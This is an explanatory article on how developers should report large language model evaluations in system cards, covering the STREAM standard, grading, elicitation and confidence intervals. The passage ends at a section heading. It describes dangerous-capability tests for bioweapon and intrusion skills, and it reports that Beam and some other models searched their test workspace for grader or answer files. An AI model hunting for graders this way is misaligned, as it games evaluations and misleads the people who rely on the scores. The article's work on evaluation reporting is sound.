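# Reporting standards for evaluations of large language models and for risk assessment in system cards

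## What is a system card, and why does its reporting matter?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. In it, the developer explains how it tested the model, what it did to limit misuse and failure, and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Most current system cards describe large language models, programs that developers first train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then train further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with software tools. Evaluations are planned tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do.

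Some of these tests measure everyday usefulness, such as programming skill. Others assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a company's computers. Outsiders may be unable to repeat this second kind of test even from a detailed description, because it may involve private versions of the model or private questions, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard. When outsiders can't repeat the tests, the system card is most of the evidence they have.

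The terms for these documents are not used consistently. McCaslin and colleagues use "model report" for the documents in which developers publish evaluations, and list "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as other names for them. Usage can vary even within one company. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has an entry for 6 February 2026 that replaces "model card" with "system card" on page 13.

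### From two pages to two hundred

The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which a team mostly from Google presented at a conference in January 2019. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions, and machine learning had nothing comparable. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

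They cared most about reporting results separately for different groups of people. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and her later work showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. A buyer could not have learned this from the documentation. The team's worked example was a program that detects smiles in photographs, and its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

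François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts over two million models, most with some form of documentation. They attribute the spread of documentation partly to competition, because developers choosing between similar models favoured documented ones.

A card for a single model does not describe the rest of the system that uses it. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that might be used in a system that flags harmful content or in one that picks posts to show people. The classifier's card would be the same in both cases. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, therefore proposed a "System Card" that describes the parts of a system and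 how they interact. In February 2022, Meta published a pilot system card for Instagram's feed ranking, meant to explain it to both expert and non-expert users.

OpenAI used the name for a different purpose. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to a system card for DALL·E 2, an image generator that the company began showing to a limited group in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, of March 2023, already closely resembles today's cards. It takes up 60 pages (41 to 100) of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and covers dangers in areas such as false but convincing text, help with attacks, weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. More than 50 experts helped OpenAI probe the model. The "system" in the title also includes the measures around the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI compared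 an early version of GPT-4 that had few safety measures with the version it launched.

By 2026 system cards had grown again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is 212 pages long. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, the model's conduct and its possible welfare. Some of the testing also helps Anthropic meet legal obligations in California and the European Union.

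Even at that length, the card does not contain the whole argument. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that argues what level of risk all its models together pose, given the protections in place. Each new card then explains whether the new model changes that assessment. The August 2026 risk report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as low and refers the reader to the August report for the grounds. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, issued for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, instead refers the reader to two earlier cards for most of the safety approach.

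### One evaluation, from task to sentence

A hypothetical case shows how a test comes to be reported in a system card. Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help a criminal with no computing training break into a small clinic's servers and demand a ransom. This is a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by what route, and with what help from the model. The criminal lacks the skill to find and exploit a flaw in a server, so the developer would test the model for that skill.

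The developer sets up 200 practice servers, each with one known flaw. The model earns a point for a server if it breaks in and leaves instructions a beginner could follow. This test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers can run on many models. Software called the harness presents each server to the model, gives it a command line and records every step. The records are too long for people to read in bulk, so a second language model, the autograder, reads them and awards the points.

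In the first run, the model solves 36 of the 200 tasks, or 18%, mainly because it refuses many of the others. Its training to refuse is a safeguard, a measure that lowers risk; a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges would be another. The developer also wants to know what the model could do for a persistent criminal, who may find a way around the refusals. So the developer tests a version without the refusal training, improves the prompts and tools, and allows more computing time for each task. Bringing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. The score rises to 124, or 62%.

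Some months earlier, the developer had announced a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it can guide a beginner through a break-in from start to finish, and the developer decided to treat a score of 70% on the benchmark as the sign that it can. The developer therefore writes in the system card that the model "scored 62% on our internal intrusion benchmark, below our threshold, and we judge the risk of misuse to be low". The developer made many choices in designing the test and interpreting its result. Unless it reports them, readers can't usefully ask whether the practice servers resemble a clinic's, how often the autograder makes mistakes, or why the cutoff is 70%.

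Real cards have the same links, but their results are less clear-cut. In the card for Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's threat models, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic counted a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and kept the safeguards it applies to models that do.

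Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, because of weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas, not because of any single score. That decision may well be right, but it is harder to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic card, the blogger thezvi agreed with the company's CB-2 decision for the newer model but still asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

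### Who reads a card, and what for

A regulator deciding whether a developer kept to its own policy, and whether a release calls for a response, needs the threat models, thresholds and reasoning more than model rankings. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. They think it matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because a developer often cannot withdraw such a release.

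Researchers need enough detail about the method to repeat a test or find any mistakes in it, so that they can decide whether to believe the result and build on it.

Business users must decide whether a model suits their purpose and what protection to add around it. François and colleagues describe what happens when they lack the information to do so, using the example of tools that detect images of child sexual abuse, a part of the industry that never adopted model cards. An engineer choosing between these tools typically cannot find out how a vendor's tool works, how often it misses AI-generated images or whether it performs equally well across skin tones. Teams then set the tool's sensitivity wrongly and assign human reviewers to the wrong places, and some abandon the tool. A model card would do little to help these teams if it appeared weeks after they bought the tool.

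The person who signs the contract may have no technical training. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, find that existing documents serve this reader badly. Model cards are written for a fairly technical audience and rely on a statement of intended use, which is of limited value for a general-purpose model because its unintended uses are the main worry. The long technical reports that AI companies publish are no easier to read. Sherman and Eisenberg propose a short profile organised by type of risk.

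The last audience is the public, including people who never chose to use the model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024 (2024)* relays the concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than it serves the people affected, and a length of 212 pages seems unlikely to help. Ordinary readers need enough information to decide whether to rely on the model for a given purpose and whether to press the company or a legislator about a danger. A plain summary would be enough, provided that it agrees with the detail behind it. Some outsiders have tried to make the documents easier to understand. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, turns them into a set of trading cards so that people can compare models and see the gaps in their reporting.

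### A good test, a full report and a safe model

Readers of a system card easily confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the test was good, whether the developer reported it fully, and whether the model is safe.

Anthropic reported fairly openly on its DNA test, though the test itself is doubtful. In the card that gives the scores, Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may fail designs that would work and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. It doubts that the results meaningfully predict what would happen in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test. A developer can also improve a test but report it poorly. When OpenAI tested o3 on an existing benchmark about laboratory protocols, it changed the questions from multiple choice to open answers to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve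 a test, but outsiders cannot follow them unless the developer documents them well.

A model's risk also depends on how well its safeguards work and who has access to it, which capability scores don't measure. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so one score for their underlying abilities applies to both. But Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos with looser safeguards to organisations it has vetted.

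A reporting standard can only settle whether the developer reported the test fully, and McCaslin and colleagues limit their own standard to that question. This limit is practical because checking for completeness requires only the report and a list of required items, such as the number of tasks. The invented intrusion benchmark would pass such a check even if its 200 servers were absurdly easy to break into. Recognizing that flaw would require some knowledge of real servers, and judging the danger to clinics would also require knowledge of criminals and clinics. Full reporting gives people with that knowledge specific details to dispute.

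### How true numbers mislead

If the developer in the intrusion benchmark example had reported only the 18% from the first run, the figure would have been correct, but readers would have concluded that the model can barely break into anything. That run mostly measured the model's willingness. Now imagine that the developer had also let the model try each server ten times, as a criminal could, and that it broke into 156 of them at least once. That is 78%, which is above the threshold. A card that reported only the 62% from single attempts would contain no false number, but readers would wrongly conclude that the model falls below the threshold.

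The 18% version has real counterparts. McCaslin and colleagues list as a fault the practice of reporting results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it might be once somebody bypasses them. They also note that a low score may reflect a lack of ability or merely weak elicitation, and a reader often cannot tell which. Small details can also matter a lot. On 3 June 2026, six days after it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The changelog lists no change to any score, but a result reached within a fixed budget is stronger evidence of ability than the same result reached with no token limit.

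A system card can omit information without anyone acting in bad faith, because several teams often contribute to it under a commercial deadline. Bad faith does occur in other industries. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, while many patients faced a substantial risk to their hearts. A doctor who carefully read the available information could still have prescribed it.

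Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever makes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to rule out misleading ones, whether deliberate or accidental, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

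## What should a report say about how each test was run?

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for what a developer must disclose about a test. STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") so far covers only benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Most of its criteria on method would also suit a test of hacking skill.

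The standard grew out of a checklist that one of the authors wrote for judging reports on such tests. The three lead authors extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts and revised the merged version after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then tried a near-final draft on two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. The final standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

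| Group | Criteria | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, what a score could prove, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The questions, answer format, answer key and graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the means of getting its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
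| Baseline performance | 5 | How people or other models did on the test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and what would have changed it |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. A multiple-choice test, for example, is exempt from the six about graders. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns 0.5 points, and a fuller requirement, which earns 1 point if the report contains all or most of it. A report that misses the minimum gets 0 on that criterion. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short of full marks on any criterion does not give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny.

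They also require the information to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. A card that referred readers to earlier cards for its test methods, as OpenAI's update for GPT-5.2 did for most of its safety approach, would lose points. The rule makes long documents longer, but readers don't have to guess whether an older description still fits the test that the developer ran.

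Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest in October 2025, when Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports with it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* McCaslin and colleagues list no newer version on the standard's page at GovAI, a research organisation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has drafted broader guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the centre, announced in February that the draft was open for public comment. The gaps that STREAM addresses also occur outside biology. *Evaluation Cards*, a general proposal tried out on 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks, describes leaderboards, model cards and company blogs that leave out what readers need to interpret a score.

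### What the test is meant to measure

A developer should name the capability a test measures and the threat model it informs, and briefly explain why the capability matters to that threat. Otherwise readers may take a test of one skill as evidence about another. In the example of the criminal who attacks a small clinic, a model might do badly on a set of cryptography puzzles. The score would be accurate, but the criminal doesn't need cryptography if the clinic's server has a well-known, unpatched flaw.

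The explanation can be short. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, published in April 2025, takes a few sentences to describe a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up from practice. The questions span all five stages of creating a biological threat and concentrate on points where a lack of know-how would hold someone up. The answers to the troubleshooting questions are meant to be known only to people who have tried the procedure. This is enough detail for a reader to challenge the test, for instance by asking whether a multiple-choice question can capture know-how at all. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what a score could prove about a dangerous capability, which is a matter of thresholds and interpretation.

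A sample question with its answer shows readers more about a test than a description can. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" covering biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts, make plans, or only give a broad summary. The same score could come from a quiz or something close to expert consultation.

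Developers hold questions back because the content may be dangerous and because a published question may end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the dangerous parts and that publishing only one question keeps most of the benefit of a private test. For full marks under STREAM, the developer must also state whether the sample is typical. An unusually easy sample would make a low score look more reassuring than it is, because readers would think the model had failed an easy test.

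### How many questions, and which ones

A report should state how many questions were on each test, because that number limits how much a score can show. On a test with ten tasks, each task moves the result by ten percentage points. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it should also give the original length and explain how it chose the part. Without that explanation, readers can't rule out that the developer dropped questions that produced unfavorable results, or that the remaining questions leave a whole skill untested.

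Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a report can explain this briefly. Reflection tested Beam, its first open-weight model, on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It used 107 of the 279 questions in the July 2026 version and left out the rest because they require images. Beam scored 52%, and Reflection warns readers not to treat this as a result for the whole benchmark. If the report had given only the test's name and the score, readers would have compared the 52% with other models' scores on the full set.

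### How an answer format hid a difference

The Virology Capabilities Test also shows why a developer should explain the answer format. SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must find every correct statement in a list. In the version Reflection used, each list has four to ten statements, and the model earns the point only if its selection matches the answer key exactly.

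For its o3 card, OpenAI used an early 350-question variant of the virology troubleshooting test in a "single select" format, in which the model picks one correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% in this format. When SecureBio later tested the two models in its recommended format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, about a quarter more correct answers. From the first scores alone, a reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

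On a question with five statements, a model that guesses blindly has a one-in-five chance if it must pick the single correct one. If it must accept or reject each statement, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections, and its chance falls to about 3%. Partial knowledge also counts for less under this stricter rule. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and its judgements are independent, it gets the whole question right with probability *q*⁵, which is 35% for *q* = 0.81 and 44% for *q* = 0.85. Real questions vary in length and the judgements are surely not independent, but a small gain in knowledge can still produce a clear gap in scores under the stricter rule. Under the easier rule, a model needs to recognise only one correct answer, so much of what else it knows never affects its score.

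Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. This is plausible, but 59% is a low ceiling and would imply that many of the remaining questions were flawed or far harder than the rest. The comparison is also imperfect because the early variant contained slightly different questions from the final one. Still, OpenAI reported that every model it tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, which is one sign that the format was too easy to be informative.

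OpenAI stated the format of the virology test but did not tell readers how that choice might affect the score. It could not have flagged a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which came out only after the card. OpenAI was clearer about its switch to open answers on ProtocolQA, the benchmark about laboratory protocols. Both the virology test and the open-ended ProtocolQA appear again in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card of May 2026, so readers still need to know which format produced each score.

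### Who decides that an answer is right

Every score depends on an answer key or, for open questions, a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. The developer should say who wrote it, give their qualifications and employer, and describe how it was checked. Unnoticed errors in the key limit how high a model can score. If one answer in ten is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90% and cannot reach a warning threshold of 95%. McCaslin and colleagues cite several well-known biology benchmarks on which scores level off well below 100%, possibly for this reason. A rubric that is too rigid can also understate a model's ability, for example by rejecting a correct quantity because it is in a different unit.

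The software that reads a model's answers can misread them. The open-source testing framework that Reflection AI used asks models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where the letters stand for the chosen statements. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the software treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign for every model before scoring and explained the change. A developer that didn't notice the fault would have reported a formatting error as a lack of knowledge. Anyone who repeated the test without knowing about the fix would get different scores and not know why.

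When people grade the answers, readers need to know how many graders there were, what qualified them, how the developer recruited them and what instructions they had. Readers also need to know whether the graders could tell which answers came from a model, since that may make them harsher or more lenient, and how the developer settled disagreements. If it excluded every disputed answer, for instance, it removed the borderline cases, and the final score is for an easier or harder test than the one the model took.

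Agreement between graders needs a number, and the obvious number can mislead. Suppose that two graders each accept 10% of a model's answers and that they agree on 90% of them. This sounds excellent. But two people who accepted answers at random at the same rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for such luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

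In this example, agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The graders disagree a good deal about which answers deserve a point, which is hard to see from the 90% figure alone.

### Checking the autograder

If an autograder marked the answers, McCaslin and colleagues ask the developer to name the model used, describe any changes to it, summarise its instructions and include a sample prompt. They also ask how many times it marked each answer and how the developer combined the marks, since an autograder may give the same answer a different mark the next time.

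A report should name any model that grades answers, because language models can favour answers from their own family. For several of its biology tests, Reflection used a jury of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. On World-Class Biology, a test with free-form answers, a majority of the three decided whether an answer was correct. Because Reflection named the jurors, readers can see that all three were also among the 13 models compared, so each helped to mark its own answers. The majority vote limits the effect of any such bias, because one juror can't pass an answer alone.

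Validation means comparing the autograder's marks with those of a more trustworthy grader, normally human experts. The experts should mark a random sample of real answers without seeing the autograder's marks. Otherwise, the autograder may have a consistent bias that nobody has measured. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct, and that the autograder rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The measured score is then 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 10% = 35.5%. A weaker model gives more wrong answers that the autograder can accept by mistake, so the same autograder inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

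For its long-form questions on biological risk, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview without safety measures as the autograder. It reports "validating agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert" and adjusting the rubric and the autograder in response to the expert's feedback, but it gives no agreement figure. One expert may have unusual standards. If OpenAI used the same answers both to adjust the autograder and to check it, the agreement would also look better than on new answers. Reporting the sample size and the agreement on new answers would have addressed this second problem and taken only one line.

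In the example that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a model, three experts with doctorates in microbiology marked a random tenth of the answers (192 of 1,920), and their marks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. A rank correlation only shows whether the autograder puts answers in the right order, so an autograder that gave every answer one point too many would still get a perfect 1. Reporting the experts' and the autograder's average marks side by side would reveal this error. Full marks on this criterion do not show that the autograder was validated, because a developer that did not validate it can also earn them by briefly explaining why.

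### Prompts, tries and limits

A low score is most likely to mislead when weak elicitation has hidden what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better prompts, tools and supporting software each raised a model's benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. They therefore ask for a list of the elicitation methods used in each test. For full marks, a report must also describe in detail how the testers developed the prompts (with examples if possible), the data used for any fine-tuning, the sampling settings, and the limits on time and tokens. They set separate requirements for reporting the model version and the safeguards active during the test.

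General statements about how tests were run are of little use. OpenAI introduces the dangerous capability tests in its o3 system card by mentioning "a variety of elicitation methods, including custom post-training", along with prompting and supporting software "where relevant". A reader can't tell from this which methods OpenAI used on which test. OpenAI does warn that the scores are lower bounds, but unless readers know how hard the testers tried, they can't judge how far the scores might fall below the model's true ability.

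The number of tries and the rule for combining them can change a score greatly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists different rules in developers' reports: pass@12 for cybersecurity challenges, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Pass@12 counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 tries succeeds. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, pass@1 is 10%, while pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Consensus@32 takes the answer the model gives most often in 32 tries. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of four wrong options 15% of the time, its consensus@32 answer would be right about nine times in ten.

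On one DNA design task, Beam averaged 27.9% over its attempts but reached 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each target. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can recognise a good answer. Without that ability, an attacker's results would be closer to the lower figure.

Token limits matter most for models that reason at length before they answer. Reflection allowed up to 65,536 tokens for each call to a model, and on the knowledge tests an answer cut off by the limit scored zero. A developer that set a lower limit without disclosing it could report that a model lacks an ability when the model had only run out of tokens. Reflection also reports that it ran every model three times on each benchmark at the highest available reasoning effort, and that the models had no tools or worked examples for the knowledge questions.

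A score overstates what a model can do elsewhere if the testers fine-tuned it on questions much like those in the test. If the model has open weights and the testers did no fine-tuning, the score may understate what others will get it to do, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

### A vague paragraph and a full one

Suppose that the developer worried about the clinic also gives its model a written test. A vague account of it might read:

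> We tested the model on an internal set of expert-written questions about network intrusion, using standard prompting and an autograder that agrees well with experts. The model scored 41%.

A full account of the same invented test could read:

> This test measures whether the model can explain to a beginner why an attempt to break into a server failed and what to try next. It informs our threat model of a criminal without computing training who attacks a small clinic, because our advisers expect such a person to get stuck at the first error. It does not measure whether the person could carry out the advice. We used 150 of the 240 questions in the full set, leaving out the 90 that require a screenshot. A question of typical difficulty is: "After three failed logins, the server stops answering me. Why, and what next?" The correct answer is that the server blocks an address after three failures,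 followed by [next step removed]. The model answers in up to 100 words and earns one point only if both the cause and the next step are right. Four outside security testers, each with at least five years' experience, wrote the questions and the rubric. Two others checked every item, and we dropped 11 on which they disagreed before we fixed the set at 240. An unmodified copy of [named model] graded each answer three times against the rubric, and we took the majority mark. Its prompt is in the appendix. Two outside experts, who did not see those marks, jointly graded a random 150 of the 750 answers. Their marks matched the grading model's on 91% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.81), and the experts and the grading model each accepted 41% of the sample. We tested the release model without its refusal training, with no fine-tuning, tools or internet access, at a temperature (the setting for randomness)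 of 1.0 and with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. We tried six prompts on 20 practice questions outside the test and used the best, which is in the appendix. The model answered each question five times and scored 41% on average over all 750 answers, including nine that hit the token limit and earned no points.

The long version reports the same score but gives critics details they can question. A security expert might object that the missing 90 questions matter because screenshots are what a confused beginner would send. Another might think that six prompts are too few. Writing the long version would take perhaps an hour with proper notes. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. A developer can also describe settings shared by several tests once.

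### What a test of an agent needs as well

An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, as in the benchmark with 200 practice servers. Its score depends as much on the test setup as on the questions, so the developer should describe the environment, the tools, the rule for success and the limit on steps or time.

OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into software, show why a report should list the tools the model could use. The model worked on a Linux system that came with common hacking tools. OpenAI reported only results without web browsing, because the challenges were public and a model with a browser could have looked up the solutions. With 12 tries at each task, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. If o3 had been given a browser and OpenAI had not disclosed it in the system card, readers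 could not have known whether the model solved the challenges itself or found the solutions online.

Help from the testers can matter even more. In another test, OpenAI asked models to steal data from a simulated online shop under three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with part of the code for a solution. Neither o3 nor o4-mini succeeded in the first two conditions, but both did so fairly reliably with the partial code. The statement that the models "completed a simulated attack on a company network" would have been true but, without these details, badly misleading.

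The environment may also contain things the testers did not mean the agent to use. In the biology tests, Reflection AI found that Beam and some other models searched their workspace for files that looked like graders or expected answers. After checking the records, it reports that none of the searches found anything helpful. If a model had found such a file, its score would have measured its skill at searching rather than at biology.

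The rules for what counts as success and how to treat unfinished attempts can change a score without anyone noticing. In one Reflection test, an agent had to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could later join. An attempt passed only if it met all four automatic checks, and each attempt was limited to 800 messages and 2.5 hours. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82.1%. Two more attempts ran out of time after Beam repeatedly called its tools incorrectly, and Reflection left them out of the score. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 23 of 30, or 76.7%. They arguably should count, because a model that can't operate its tools has not done the task. Reflection disclosed the exclusion, so readers can calculate the score either way.

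For the benchmark with 200 practice servers, on which the model scored 62%, the developer could add this to its card:

> Each server runs on a closed network without internet access. The model starts at a command line on a separate Linux machine with standard scanning tools, and we tell it nothing about the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves a random code stored on the server and leaves instructions that the autograder judges a beginner could follow. We stop an attempt after 300 commands or two hours. Sixteen attempts reached one of these limits, and we counted them as failures.

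If all 16 had succeeded with more time, the model would have solved 140 of the 200 tasks (70%) instead of 124. The developer had said it would require stronger safeguards at a score of 70%.

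## How should scores and their uncertainty be reported?

In the intrusion example, the model broke into 124 of 200 practice servers, or 62%. Readers want to know how the model would do against servers like the clinic's, which was not among the 200. The 62% is exact for the servers tested but only an estimate for others of the same kind, and another 200 servers would probably have given a somewhat different score.

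*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from an infinite, imaginary pool of similar questions. The score then estimates the model's average over the whole pool, and standard statistical methods show how far off that estimate is likely to be. The assumption is useful but not literally true, since people write test questions rather than sampling them. No calculation can correct for questions that differ from the ones readers care about.

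STREAM (McCaslin et al.) gives half marks for reporting a measure of uncertainty with the score, and full marks if the developer also states how many times it ran the test.

### The margin around one score

The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a test score and the average over the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it depends on the share of correct answers, *p*, and the number of questions, *n*:

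standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The standard error of its score is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from 75.6% to 90.4%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions from the same pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the model's average score across the whole pool.

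On small tests, fewer of them do. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which only holds well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true average. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, the formula gave some intervals that ran past the possible range of scores and others with no width at all. For right-or-wrong answers they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

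(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For 83 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 89%, the same range that ISED gives. For the intrusion benchmark it runs from 55% to 68%, just short of the developer's 70% cutoff. Miller recommends the simpler formula, which is fine for tests with thousands of questions, but tests that need expert authors are rarely that long. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to make. The two formulas nearly agree on long tests, so a developer can use Wilson's for tests of any length. The margin is wider for part of a test, and can reach 20 points for a subgroup of 25 questions.

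The choice of formula matters most when the count is zero. Suppose a developer makes 300 attempts to get a harmful answer from its model and never succeeds. The simple formula gives a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. But a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 independent attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer has therefore shown that the rate is probably below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 such attempts by users would produce about 1,000 harmful answers, so it is much better to report "0 of 300 (95% upper limit about 1%)" than "the model never complied".

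### Questions that belong together

These formulas treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 200 practice servers have only 50 different flaws, with four servers for each flaw, and a model that can exploit a flaw succeeds on all four. The developer has then in effect run 50 tests, of which the model passed 31. The score is still 62%, but the margin is about 13 points instead of 7.

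Most tests fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys of related people or places:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, in both orders. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the margin grows.

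Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. The clustered error was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Readers can't guess how much the two errors will differ, so Miller wants reports to give the number of groups next to the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data.

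Repeated answers create the same problem. In the full account of the invented written test, the model scored 41% over 750 answers, five to each of 150 questions. A developer that treated them as 750 independent results would report a margin of 3.5 points. If all five answers to a question always got the same score, the true margin would be about 8 points, because four out of five answers would add no information. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 150 averages.

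Asking each question more than once reduces the variance of a score (the square of its standard error), but only to a limit. In a worked example by Miller in which difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats in this example can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Some testers instead lower the temperature so that the model gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and may change the score, from 67% to 75% in one of his examples.

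### Comparing two models

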